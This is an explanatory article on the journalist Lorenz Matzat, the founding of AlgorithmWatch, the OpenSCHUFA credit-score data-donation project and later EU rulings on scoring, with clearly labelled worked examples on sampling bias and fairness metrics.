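# Lorenz Matzat, AlgorithmWatch and algorithmic accountability

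## From data journalism to the founding of AlgorithmWatch, 2010 to 2016

Lorenz Matzat is a German journalist and software entrepreneur, and one of the four founders of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin. It examines automated decision-making (ADM), in which companies and public authorities use software to prepare or carry out decisions about people, for example by calculating credit scores. The software may follow simple rules or use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that outsiders, including the people affected, can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the system works. Algorithmic accountability means making those who commission, build and use such software answer for its effects. Matzat also uses the term for a journalistic method, which he came to from data journalism.

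Matzat earned a degree in political science and worked as a freelance journalist and in adult education, according to his SFSCON speaker biography, *Lorenz Matzat*. By early 2011 he was editing the Open Data Blog at ZEIT Online, the website of the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, and had just founded a small data journalism agency, OpenDataCity, with one partner. He also started Lokaler, a company that supplies map software to newspapers and magazines. Langer (2011), in *Daten rücken in den Fokus*, counted only about a dozen journalists and programmers in Germany who worked intensively on data journalism.

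Data journalism puts one or more datasets at the centre of a story, often with an interactive graphic that lets readers explore them. Elmer and Matzat (2024), in *Handbuch Daten und KI im Journalismus*, trace it to Philip Meyer, an American reporter who in 1973 urged his colleagues to use surveys, statistics and experiments from the social sciences. Data journalism came late to Germany. The news agency dpa built a regional data team in 2007 but closed it three years later for lack of demand. When WikiLeaks and its media partners published the Afghanistan war logs in 2010, Spiegel Online could not match the graphics that the Guardian and the New York Times were already publishing online. In Langer's report, Matzat described the new genre as an overlap of infographics, interactive storytelling and investigative research.

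### The phone map and the train monitor

OpenDataCity became known through a project that began with a lawsuit. Malte Spitz, a Green Party politician, wanted to show people who thought they had nothing to hide what phone companies stored about them. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, he asked Deutsche Telekom for his records in 2009, sued after several failed attempts to get them, and received six months of data in a settlement.

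ZEIT Online approached Matzat around 1 February 2011 and asked what he could do with the spreadsheet. Matzat (2011), in *Guest post*, recalls that his first idea was to retell a single day. When he looked more closely at the roughly 36,000 rows, he found "not much to tell". The phone's location was recorded only as the mast it had contacted, so Spitz could seem to stand still in Berlin for hours while he crossed the area one mast served. The single day would still work as a static picture, and that idea went to the printed paper. For the website, he proposed an interactive map with a timeline of all 181 days.

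Venohr's *The Tell-All Telephone* gives ZEIT Online's account and explains how the positions were determined. Each mast carries three antennas, each covering a sector of 120 degrees. Matzat and the programmer Michael Kreil worked out that the stored position indicated the phone's direction from the mast. They then matched the records with a state agency's map of the masts. It helped that Spitz's phone fetched e-mail about every ten minutes. Venohr writes that there was a position for each of the 260,640 minutes, but Matzat puts the coverage at about 80 per cent of the period, so some of the movement on the screen must be estimated. ZEIT Online added Spitz's tweets and blog entries, so the map also showed what he did during his working week.

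Matzat's part is fairly clear because he described it within weeks. He proposed the map, hired Kreil, and dealt with the editors and their IT department. He credits Kreil with the programming and with ideas such as the navigable calendar below the map. Together the two men spent 12 to 14 working days on the project. Venohr says that ZEIT Online chose to withhold whom Spitz had called, but Matzat says the phone company had deleted that information before anyone at the agency saw the data.

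After the New York Times wrote about the map, two US senators asked the four main American carriers how long they kept such records. The map also won a Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online journalism. Elmer and Matzat write that a piece of data journalism first won the award in 2011, and they almost certainly mean this map.

Matzat concluded from the work that data journalism gives readers an environment in which to do their own research and make up their own minds. His partners were less sure. Venohr told Rajamäki (2012), in *Datenjournalismus*, that he opposed handing readers the data and leaving the research to them, since journalists are responsible for saying what matters. Readers could explore the map freely, but its makers had already framed the issue for them. In the animation, a line runs ahead of the dot that stands for Spitz, as if Big Brother knew where he was going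 before he did. Marco Maas, a managing partner of OpenDataCity, concedes in *Wie Daten Geschichten erzählen* that this detail interprets the issue in a way readers will not notice at first glance.

For the second project, the Zugmonitor, or train monitor, OpenDataCity and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, gathered delays across the German rail network and showed them on an online map. They also released the underlying data. *German train monitor provides access to train delay data* (2012) describes 150 days of delays, from 2 October 2011 to 1 March 2012, which anyone could download and analyse. Stefan Plöchinger, who ran the newspaper's website, told Rajamäki that the railway needed a graphic because nobody can take in a hundred connections listed in a text. Matzat's share is harder to establish here than for the phone map. He and Plöchinger presented the monitor at a conference, and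 the programme entry, re:publica's *Zugmonitor* (2012), lists the idea, the process, the obstacles and the reactions among their topics, but does not identify who did what.

The monitor could show which trains were often late. The conference entry also raised the question of structural problems behind the delays. To answer that, somebody would have to look beyond the table of delays at how the railway plans its timetable and what it counts as late.

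### From the dataset to the whole process

Matzat's 2016 beginners' guide, *Datenjournalismus*, still belongs to the older approach. He calls data journalism the tool that lets journalists do justice to the digitisation of society, business and science, and his chapters run from file formats through obtaining and cleaning data to publication. No chapter heading is about investigating software that others use to make decisions.

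He set out that further step in an essay published in *Medienbildung für alle*, edited by Brüggemann, Eder and Tillmann (2019). He wrote that algorithmic accountability is related to data journalism but covers everything that happens to the data. The investigation starts with who commissioned the software and for what purpose. It then examines the design and development, the data used in testing and daily operation, how people use the results, and the consequences for those affected. The essay appeared three years after AlgorithmWatch's launch, so it is a settled, retrospective description of the method.

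Matzat's model case was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 18,000 people in one Florida county through a public records request and compared them with what those people later did. The program had wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis and kept its calculation method secret.

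The dataset alone would not have been enough in this case. Northpointe had calibrated one version of the tool for men and another for women, but the county was using the men's version for both. Diakopoulos cites this in *The Algorithms Beat* as an example of human misuse. An expert could have read all the code without finding the fault, because it lay in how the county used the program.

Matzat credited the idea to Nicholas Diakopoulos, an American journalism researcher, whose report *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting: On the Investigation of Black Boxes* came out in early 2014. It proposed that reporters start investigating socially important software. Diakopoulos has since explained how they can do this when the code is secret, by varying the inputs, recording the outputs, and building a theory of what connects them. He advises reporters to focus more on outcomes than on the exact mechanism,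 since evidence of discrimination is often more useful as a first step than an explanation of it. Matzat's version requires more than such tests, because commissioning and design leave few traces in the outputs. A reporter who wants to know why an agency bought a program needs documents and people who will talk.

Matzat also lists four operations that software uses to reach decisions. He gives no source for the list, but Diakopoulos names the same four, along with plain calculation. The examples here are mostly his.

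- **Prioritising** puts things in order, as a search engine does with its results. Whatever lands at the bottom gets little attention.
- **Classifying** assigns a person or thing to a category, such as high or low risk of reoffending. It can go wrong in two directions, by putting someone into a category where they do not belong or by missing someone who does.
- **Associating** establishes connections. Facebook's suggestions of people a user may know are one case, and in at least one instance they revealed a sex worker's real identity to her clients.
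- **Filtering** lets some things through and holds others back, as when YouTube Kids tries to keep violent videos from children.

Most systems combine these functions. A children's video service, for example, must classify a film as unsuitable before it can filter it out. Matzat listed the four to show that nearly all programs marketed as machine learning perform one or more of them, as does much simpler software. A reporter can therefore ask about either kind of program what it sorts, by which criteria, and who chose those criteria.

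### Four founders and a manifesto

Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist in Germany who had co-founded the online magazine iRights.info, read the report. Spielkamp (2017), in *AlgorithmWatch*, says the report prompted the discussions that led to the organisation, though he dates it to early 2015. He says he tried for four years to get money for workshops on what journalists could contribute to algorithmic accountability, but the donors he approached did not know what he was talking about. He then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation with Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. Their application included a project on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. The foundation rejected the application.

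Spielkamp told Odenthal (2018), in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*, that an e-mail then arrived from Matzat, who had reserved the internet domain and the Twitter name "Algorithmwatch". The group wrote a mission statement and a manifesto and published them without funding, hoping that visible public interest would attract money. The first grant came a year later.

Zweig's slides, *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, introduce the new organisation's four founders by profession. Zweig was a professor at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern and worked on algorithms. Lorena Jaume-Palasí was a legal philosopher at the University of Munich, Spielkamp was a journalist, and Matzat was a data journalist and the founder of Lokaler, so he was the one who combined reporting with the software business. The slides sum up the mission in four verbs: observe, explain, connect and help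 to shape.

The website went live on 4 May 2016 with a short notice in which AlgorithmWatch (2016) promised position papers, background and news. Odenthal dates the founding to the end of 2015, while a later press release from AlgorithmWatch gives 2017, which may refer to the non-profit company that Matzat and Spielkamp went on to run. ProPublica's COMPAS investigation appeared on 23 May 2016 and became the example the four founders cited for years.

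AlgorithmWatch's founding text, *The ADM Manifesto*, is a joint work, so nothing in it can be credited to Matzat alone. It uses the phrase "algorithmic decision making", though Matzat later preferred "automated" to "algorithmic". The founders saw both "enormous dangers" and "enormous promise" in the technology, and insisted that no law of nature makes it a black box. The manifesto then sets out five theses.

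1. ADM is never neutral.
2. Its creators are responsible for its results, and the designer is not the only creator.
3. ADM has to be intelligible, so that democratic control is possible.
4. Democratic societies have a duty to bring this about, through technology, regulation and suitable oversight institutions.
5. "We have to decide how much of our freedom we allow ADM to preempt."

A diagram in Zweig's slides helps explain the second thesis, that ADM is never neutral. It shows what she calls a long chain of responsibility, in which each step involves choices. Researchers develop a method of analysis and computer scientists turn it into code. Data scientists choose among the methods and select data that institutions or companies have collected. Somebody then interprets the result, and somebody decides what to do. The diagram also shows a weakness in the thesis, because everyone in such a long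 chain can blame someone else. Zweig left the matter open. Beside the words "algorithm accountability" she wrote journalism, society, politics, institutions, companies and law, each with a question mark.

The third thesis raises a similar problem, because the founders did not say to whom a system must be intelligible. The German word, *nachvollziehbar*, suggests that a person can retrace the steps. Two years later Spielkamp was still weighing the alternatives, when he asked Odenthal's readers to consider whether a company should publish its algorithm to everyone or open it only to a body with the right to inspect it. The fifth thesis is sharper in English than in German. The German wording concerns how much freedom "we" want to transfer to ADM, which implies a deliberate act, whereas the English verb "preempt" implies that the freedom may be gone before anyone has decided anything.

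The manifesto also defines ADM as a process in six steps. People design procedures to gather data, gather the data, design algorithms, and use them to analyse the data. The results are then interpreted using a "human-defined interpretation model", and the system acts automatically according to a decision-making model that humans also define.

School catchment areas are a good test of this definition. Suppose a Berlin district wants software to draw the areas for its primary schools, so that a child's address determines the school. (The district and its figures are invented.) The first step is for officials to decide which records to use: children's addresses, places at each school, walking routes, perhaps the share of poor families in each street. If they leave out the share of poor families, the software cannot take social mix into account. The second step is to collect these records.

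For the third step, the programmers need a way to compare maps. They could score each map by taking the average walk to school in metres and adding a penalty of *w* metres for each percentage point by which the schools differ in their share of poor children. The software would then pick the map with the lower score. On map A, the average walk is 600 metres and the schools differ by 40 points, so the score is 600 + 40*w*. On map B, the average walk is 750 metres and the schools differ by 10 points, so the score is 750 + 10*w*. The software picks A if *w* is below 5 and B if *w* is above 5.

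The fourth step, the analysis, is arithmetic, which the computer will do correctly. But a person has to choose *w*, which sets how much further children should walk for the sake of mixed schools, because no dataset contains the right value. That person may be an elected councillor or a programmer who was given no instructions. The fifth step needs another human rule, such as rejecting any map that makes a child walk more than two kilometres.

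The definition is hard to apply to the sixth step. The case fits if the software assigns the places and sends out the letters, but if the district council debates the map and votes on it, nothing has acted automatically, and on a literal reading this is no longer ADM. A literal reading also excludes COMPAS, which gives an estimate to a judge, who then decides the sentence. In practice the founders used the term more broadly. Matzat's essay includes the preparation of decisions as well as their execution, and Spielkamp told Odenthal that the systems he had in mind were not always fully automatic, though they had "great influence on the subsequent decision".

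## OpenSCHUFA: investigating credit scores with donated data, 2018 to 2026

Credit scoring fits the founders' definition of ADM about as poorly as COMPAS does, because one company's software produces a number and another company acts on it. In Germany the number usually comes from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. The law professor Katja Langenbucher writes in *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring* that SCHUFA holds data on 68 million people and has a de facto monopoly. Banks check its score before they lend, and landlords, phone companies, utilities and sometimes employers check it too. The score affects how much a bank will lend and on what terms, according to Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

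In 2018 SCHUFA gave its scores as percentages. A score of 97.41 meant, roughly, that it expected 97 out of 100 people with similar records to pay what they owed. Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018), in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz*, identify the method as logistic regression, which multiplies each trait by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The method is explained in any statistics textbook, but SCHUFA did not disclose its weights, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that it did not have to. In a survey that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, two out of three Germans wrongly believed that their occupation and wealth went into the score.

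A single SCHUFA entry can prevent someone from renting a flat. Fluter's *Du kriegst nichts mehr* describes how its writer discovered while flat-hunting that SCHUFA had a payment default of 103.63 euros on file. The writer could not tell whether it came from an overlooked reminder or a stolen identity.

### The 2017 search study

In data donation, many people hand over their own records so that researchers can study a hidden system from outside. AlgorithmWatch tried this on Google before the German federal election of 2017. Volunteers installed a browser plugin that searched for the same 16 politicians and parties at fixed times and sent back the results. Zweig led the development, and six state media authorities paid for it.

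Krafft and Zweig (2018) report in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* that two volunteers' search results for a politician differed on average by only one or two links. For parties the difference was three or four links, many of them to local branches, so a user in Berlin saw the Berlin Social Democrats and a user in Munich saw the Munich ones. At least for Google and these search terms, this was evidence against the "filter bubble", the theory that personalised services give each user a separate picture of the world. The volunteers did not represent the population, and few people search for a party by typing only its name.

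Published participant counts conflict. Krafft and Zweig count over 4,000 people and almost six million search results. Christina Elmer, writing in *Algorithms in the Spotlight* from the perspective of the project's media partner, Der Spiegel, gives about 4,400 participants. But Bruns (2025), in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, gives 1,500 participants and eight million datasets, based on notes from a talk by Spielkamp. The higher figure of over 4,000 participants is safer because it comes from people who worked on the study and wrote soon after it.

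The plugin let the researchers control what went into the system. Everyone searched for the same words at the same time, so the researchers could attribute most differences in the results to the user or the place. With SCHUFA, outsiders can only collect scores that it has already given to real people, because they can't submit an invented customer's data and see the resulting score.

### Thirty thousand requests

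In February 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, set out to do this with a joint project called OpenSCHUFA. The project credits list Matzat alone under "Idea & Project lead" and also name him as one of five people responsible for concept and realisation, with Walter Palmetshofer, Arne Semsrott, Spielkamp and Marc Thümmler (AlgorithmWatch, 2019). The credits do not show how the five divided the work. Elmer, however, recalls that several parties had the idea at more or less the same time.

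The project began with a crowdfunding appeal, OpenSCHUFA (2018), which ran from 14 February to 15 March. It had a minimum target of 30,000 euros and a full budget of 50,000, with 22,000 for software, 11,000 for data analysis and publications, and the rest for management, tax and fees. The campaign raised enough to build the software.

Donors then had to get their records. Everyone in Germany may ask SCHUFA for a free copy once a year, and the organisers sent people to selbstauskunft.net, a website that prepared the request. The copy arrived by post four to six weeks later. People sent more than 8,000 requests in the first week, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation, and by November the total had passed 30,000.

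The upload portal was due to open in May. Donors photographed or scanned the main table of the printout, without their name or address, and software converted the images to text. They could also answer questions about their age, gender, country of birth, income, postcode, children, house moves and missed credit payments. Only about one in ten people who had requested a record uploaded it. In CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019), Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at Der Spiegel, told Diakopoulos that the organisers could not remind people to upload their records when the letter came. To protect donors' anonymity, they had not collected e-mail addresses.

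That same May the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. It was meant to strengthen people's access to their data, but SCHUFA's free reports now contained less information and left out the scores for different versions of the formula. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) could not use records issued after the change, so it had to drop its plan to appeal to groups missing from the sample.

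The data teams of Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, analysed the records and published their findings on 28 November 2018. Elmer explains that the teams stayed separate from the two non-profits because they did not want to depend on a crowdfunded campaign.

Published counts of the records differ. *SCHUFA, a black box*, AlgorithmWatch's announcement of the results, mentions more than 3,000 donations and roughly 2,000 analysed reports, while Elmer and the headline of Spiegel Online's article on its methods give 2,800. The figures probably count what people uploaded, what the newsrooms received, and what remained after they set aside incomplete or unreadable records, though none of the accounts explains the difference.

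### What the donated records could show

Some donors had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them, such as a default. This does not show that the scoring procedure was "broken", as the Open Knowledge Foundation concluded. Suppose 100 people without any negative entry each have a score of 90 per cent. If ten of them later fail to pay, the scores were accurate, even though the other ninety would have reason to feel badly treated. To check SCHUFA's accuracy, the journalists would have needed to know what the donors did afterwards. OpenSCHUFA lacked that information, which ProPublica had for the defendants in Florida.

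The journalists also found that SCHUFA knew little about many people. Köppen, who headed the broadcaster's data team, writes in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* (2021) that SCHUFA had stored at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people in the dataset. A score with two decimal places looks more exact than such limited data can justify.

The most solid finding was that a person's score could vary with the version used. SCHUFA had introduced four versions since 1997 and sold several of them side by side, each in variants for banks, mail-order firms and other industries. In one case that AlgorithmWatch reports, the same person's scores under versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent. This comparison does not depend on who else donated, because both scores describe the same person using the same data. One case is not enough to establish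 how common such gaps were, but Köppen writes that scores differed widely between versions across the dataset. SCHUFA described the newer versions as more accurate, so a customer could get worse terms because the bank was still buying an old one. SCHUFA planned to retire version 1 in June 2018 and version 2 a year later.

Banks may have had a legitimate reason for being slow to adopt new versions of the SCHUFA score. banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* explains that regulators require a bank to show over a minimum number of years that a score separates good borrowers from bad. When SCHUFA releases a new version, the bank's own files contain only the old one.

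The findings on age and sex are much weaker. Older people, women and people who seldom moved had better scores in the sample. Elmer goes further and writes that, according to the results, the score discriminates against certain groups. But the donors selected themselves, which can create differences between groups that do not exist in the population.

In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 young men and 2,000 of 10,000 older men have a poor score, so age makes no difference. Young men with poor scores are angrier, and 4% of them donate their records, compared with 1% of all the other men. The portal then receives 80 poor and 80 good scores from the young men, but 20 poor and 80 good scores from the older men. Half of the young donors have a poor score, compared with a fifth of the older donors. Nobody knows whether OpenSCHUFA's donors behaved like this, and nobody can rule it out without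 information on the people who didn't donate.

Even a random sample would not have revealed the formula. Young people have shorter credit histories, move more often and earn less, so a formula that deducts points for being 22 can produce much the same scores as one that rewards a long-held bank account. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change one trait and keep the rest fixed. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed an interface through which outsiders could do this by entering test cases, and argued that it required only political will from lawmakers.

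A later master's thesis, *Case study about the influence of social dimensions on solvency scores*, published under the name waackph, drew more findings from the same records. It compared people with similar characteristics and used two statistical models on the bank and mail-order scores. Age had a clear effect, with older donors getting better scores. Women had a small advantage in the earlier versions, stronger in the mail-order score, but it had almost disappeared by version 3. Living in eastern or western Germany made no reliable difference. The thesis treats the age effect as strong evidence of "discrimination bias", but only within the OpenSCHUFA dataset, where age was also associated with income, employment and family status.

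The campaign had advertised itself with the words "cracking the SCHUFA code". In November 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation was still trying to decipher parts of the formula, so mySociety's *The impacts of OpenSCHUFA on credit scoring transparency in Germany* wrongly states that the project reverse engineered SCHUFA's algorithms. AlgorithmWatch concluded only that crowdsourcing could "at least begin to shed some light" on such systems.

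### SCHUFA's defence

SCHUFA responded within days of the launch, and *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (2018), in the banking journal *bank und markt*, printed the statement at length. SCHUFA argued that only people who wanted to manipulate their score had any use for the details of the formula, and that competitors in countries with weaker data protection could copy it. It also said that other companies used scoring with far greater effects on society, and that consumers who sent their records to strangers risked fraud. Finally, it pointed out that AlgorithmWatch received money from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation tied to a group that owned a rival credit bureau, and that the campaign did not target that bureau.

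The last point was a fair reason to ask why the campaign had picked SCHUFA, but it has no bearing on whether the scores differed between versions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had a good reply to the concern about manipulation. If people learn that late payment harms their score and start paying on time, everybody gains. Manipulation becomes a problem when a score rewards something that does not itself make people pay. A health insurer would likewise be foolish to reward members for joining a gym they never visit. Gigerenzer and colleagues wanted bureaus to disclose all traits and weights but not the source code.

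When the results came out, SCHUFA gave the journalists extensive answers but forbade them to quote or summarise those answers. It did say that the sample covered 0.0042 per cent of the 67.5 million people on file, or about 2,800 people. Pollsters describe whole countries with samples of that size, so how people came to be in the sample matters more than how many there were. bank und markt's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018) also raised the selection problem, suggesting that people with poor scores may have been the most likely to donate.

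The journal also defended the low scores of young men. It argued that debt statistics from several sources show they are more often over-indebted than other groups, and that no automatic credit check could work without such statistics. It also rejected the complaint that SCHUFA scored some people on little information, arguing that if SCHUFA needed a hundred pieces of information before it could score anyone, young people starting out would get no credit.

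### The Finnish loan applicant

Finland had already dealt with the question of group statistics. AlgorithmWatch's page *Lorenz Matzat (he/him)* lists one article under his name, *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an excerpt from the organisation's January 2019 report *Automating Society*.

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults, and the company did not ask about or check his income. It relied on a score from an outside provider, which awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The provider gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and the man would have got the loan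 if he had been a woman or spoken Swedish.

Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not have to give him reasons. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In April 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros. The company insisted that no outside body should define its credit criteria and said it would appeal, but never did. The article concludes that a lender may still calculate a score for someone with no credit history but may not base its decision on that score alone.

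The law can forbid a lender to use a trait even if it predicts default. Suppose six in 100 men default and four in 100 women. Sex then predicts default, and a lender who ignores it will lose a little money. But 94 of the 100 men would have paid, and a law against discrimination can forbid the lender to penalise them for the other six. The defence in bank und markt, that this is how statistics works, covers only prediction. According to the article, the Finnish tribunal held that nobody can infer a person's ability to pay from where they live, even with statistical methods. Lenders' data could refute that factual claim. The ruling would stand without it, because the tribunal could have accepted that the statistics were right and still prohibited their use.

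OpenSCHUFA could not answer either question for Germany. It had no data on later payments, so it could not test whether the scores predicted them, and it could not show which traits SCHUFA used because it did not have the formula. The ombudsman in Finland had legal powers and one well-documented case, which were enough to establish what would have happened to the same man if his mother tongue had been different.

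The German consumer federation vzbv later pressed for a legal ban on such traits. Its *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) argues that a person who always pays can get a bad score because their neighbours do not. It adds that if moving house lowers the score, people have a reason to stay put but no added reason to pay their bills on time.

### The EU court and the new score

The decisive change came through lawsuits. A consumer's request for information from SCHUFA led to a case in which the European Court of Justice had to interpret a GDPR rule on fully automated decisions. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, not SCHUFA. On 7 December 2023 the court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. Otherwise, Langenbucher explains, consumers would fall into a gap, because the bank would count as the decision-maker but only SCHUFA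 could explain the score. Like Matzat in his essay, the court treated preparing a decision as part of deciding.

The ruling left open how heavily a lender must rely on the score for it to apply. A regional court in Bamberg later found that banks do rely on SCHUFA's score that heavily, but vzbv points out that other consumers cannot be sure the same holds for them unless they sue too.

On 27 February 2025 the court decided what a bureau has to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused to extend a woman's contract at ten euros a month because of a score from the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked the bureau about the score, it sent her one that showed excellent credit. According to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining credit scores* (2025), the ruling requires the bureau to explain in clear language the procedure and principles it applied to her data, and a complicated formula is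 not enough. It could tell her, for instance, how far her score would have changed with different data. It cannot simply invoke trade secrets, because a court or authority may examine the material and decide what she gets to see. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body to produce the explanations, because a bureau that alone has access to its model can choose the examples that make it look best.

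Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* dates SCHUFA's announcement of its new score to May 2024, after the first of these rulings and nine months before the second. SCHUFA introduced the score in March 2026. Langenbucher, Bauer and vzbv do not mention OpenSCHUFA in their accounts of the rulings and the new score, and no other account connects OpenSCHUFA to either. The sources document its influence only on public debate. Spiegel's first article reached about 335,000 readers, and after the results came out the consumer protection minister demanded that citizens learn which traits count and how much. Elmer saw no fundamental change in how politicians dealt with such systems.

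With the new score, SCHUFA discloses much of what OpenSCHUFA was looking for. Profee, a money-transfer company, lists criteria and their points, such as 66 for new loans, and says readers can estimate their own score on SCHUFA's website. According to IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*, an online account also shows people how their score might change if they took out an instalment loan or cancelled a credit card. This is close to the kind of explanation the court had suggested.

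Complaints soon followed. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. They were chosen because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are. One man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros available objected to his score of 695. Others had lost points by switching to a cheaper provider. Some asked SCHUFA why their score had fallen and received only general explanations. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks. People also complained about criteria such as the age of their oldest credit card and the time spent at their current address, and a 22-year-old will do badly on both however reliably he pays. A new section of Germany's data protection act regulates scoring in more detail from November 2026. In June, vzbv still considered it unsettled how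 consumers would find out whether a score had prevented them from getting a loan or a phone contract.

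## Matzat's proposals for regulating automated decisions, and the law since 2019

SCHUFA did not disclose its main criteria until 2026, and then only for its own score. Matzat had argued for a general duty to disclose how decision software works in the 2019 essay that also describes his journalistic method. A longer list of recommendations had appeared that April in *Atlas of Automation* (Matzat, Zielinski and colleagues, 2019), a survey of decision software in Germany that Matzat edited for AlgorithmWatch. Seven other people contributed and the chapters are unsigned, so it is impossible to tell which proposals were his.

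### From labels to intelligibility

Matzat does not object to handing tasks to machines. In his essay for Brüggemann and colleagues, he writes that software can save money and keep human moods and prejudices out of a selection, for instance when a company chooses among job applicants. For him, the problem is that people can build their own prejudices into the tasks and rules they give the software, deliberately or without noticing.

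Matzat's example of deliberate abuse is the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed engines to run differently during emissions tests. He believed that compulsory accountability procedures would have made the fraud harder. The case partly supports him. Testing the engines from outside had failed because the software was built to pass the test, so inspectors needed to know how it worked. But a company that cheats on a test can also leave the cheating out of its documentation, so someone would have had to compare the documents with the software.

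Matzat then considers several remedies. A labelling duty would tell people that software had a part in a decision about them. He calls this a sensible step, and Germany already had a model in a 2013 law that requires high-frequency traders to flag their automated trades. But a label would not show whether the decision was lawful or free of discrimination. Publishing source code would not be enough either, because nobody can tell how a complex system works without other information, such as the data that trained it. Matzat writes that giving people the reasons for a decision is a step in the right direction, though an explanation is of little use to someone a self-driving car has run over to protect somebody else.

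He concludes that the demand should be for intelligibility (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*) instead of transparency. Intelligibility means that how an algorithm works must be documented. The Atlas adds that people need to know which data a system uses and for what purpose.

At Germany's federal employment agency, for example, at least 12,500 people could use a program that calculated a jobseeker's chances on the labour market, and Matzat and colleagues could not find out how it did so. A label would have told jobseekers that the estimate existed, and the code would have shown the calculation. Documentation in Matzat's sense would also have to explain which data the estimate rests on and how staff are supposed to use it. He does not specify who should be able to read this material. In his essay, he asks that data and algorithms be disclosed "or made accessible", which could mean publishing them or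 letting an inspector examine them.

### COMPAS and what disclosure cannot settle

Matzat's main evidence was ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Its scores from 2013 and 2014 had wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. In Matzat's summary, only about 20 per cent of the people predicted to commit a violent crime had done so. The figure was about 60 per cent when ProPublica counted every kind of offence, down to driving without a licence. According to Matzat, the secrecy of the program's maker, Northpointe, made it impossible to establish how the discrimination arose.

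Disclosure would have helped less than he suggests, because a gap of this kind can arise from a score that works equally well for both groups by two reasonable standards. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people whom a program flags as high-risk reoffend (its precision, or PPV), and that it misses 35 per cent of those who reoffend (its miss rate, or FNR). Both figures are the same for groups A and B. The groups differ only in their base rate *p*, the share of people who reoffend, which is 50 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. The 60 per cent is close to ProPublica's figure for all offences, and the other numbers are invented.

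| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend and were flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Do not reoffend but were flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 43% | 29% |

The last row is the false positive rate, and a formula gives it directly:

false positive rate = [*p*/(1−*p*)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

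The first factor is the ratio of people who reoffend to people who do not. The second is the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, here two to three. The third is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. If the second and third factors are the same for both groups, only a difference in base rates can make the results differ, and it will do so whenever the program makes any wrong flags.

A company could therefore be right that a high score means the same thing in both groups, and a critic could also be right that people in group A who will never reoffend are much more likely to be flagged than those in group B. Giving both groups a false positive rate of 43 per cent would wrongly flag 260 people in group B instead of 173, and only half of the flags in that group would then be correct. A stricter threshold for group A would spare some people in that group but miss more of those who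 do reoffend. The right choice depends on which mistake a society considers worse, so nobody can find it by reading the code.

Matzat's emphasis on the data is still relevant here. The base rate comes from records, and if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group will appear to reoffend more. Someone who knows where the data came from might notice this, but the formula alone would not reveal it. Having to document the purpose could also force a company to state which errors it tried to keep equal.

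Base rates also help to explain the 20 per cent for violent crime, because predictions of rare events produce many false alarms. The Atlas has a clearer case from Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the police and the railway tested face recognition with a false alarm rate of about 0.7 per cent. With 90,000 passengers a day, the system would wrongly flag roughly 600 people daily. If ten wanted people passed through each day and the cameras recognised eight, in line with the official detection rate of 80 per cent, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the test reached even 80 per cent only by combining the results of three systems.

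### How the Atlas scored software

AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation* (2019) used participation (*Teilhabe*) as its measure. Its introduction defines this as access to public goods and services and the ability to claim one's rights. The team first identified groups who might be excluded because of their age, gender, origin or status, for example as jobseekers. It then looked for situations in which these groups encounter decision software, such as dealings with public authorities, and listed the products in use there. Most of the information came from literature and the internet, but the team sometimes also asked makers or operators. The accompanying database had about 150 entries at its launch, including organisations and regulations.

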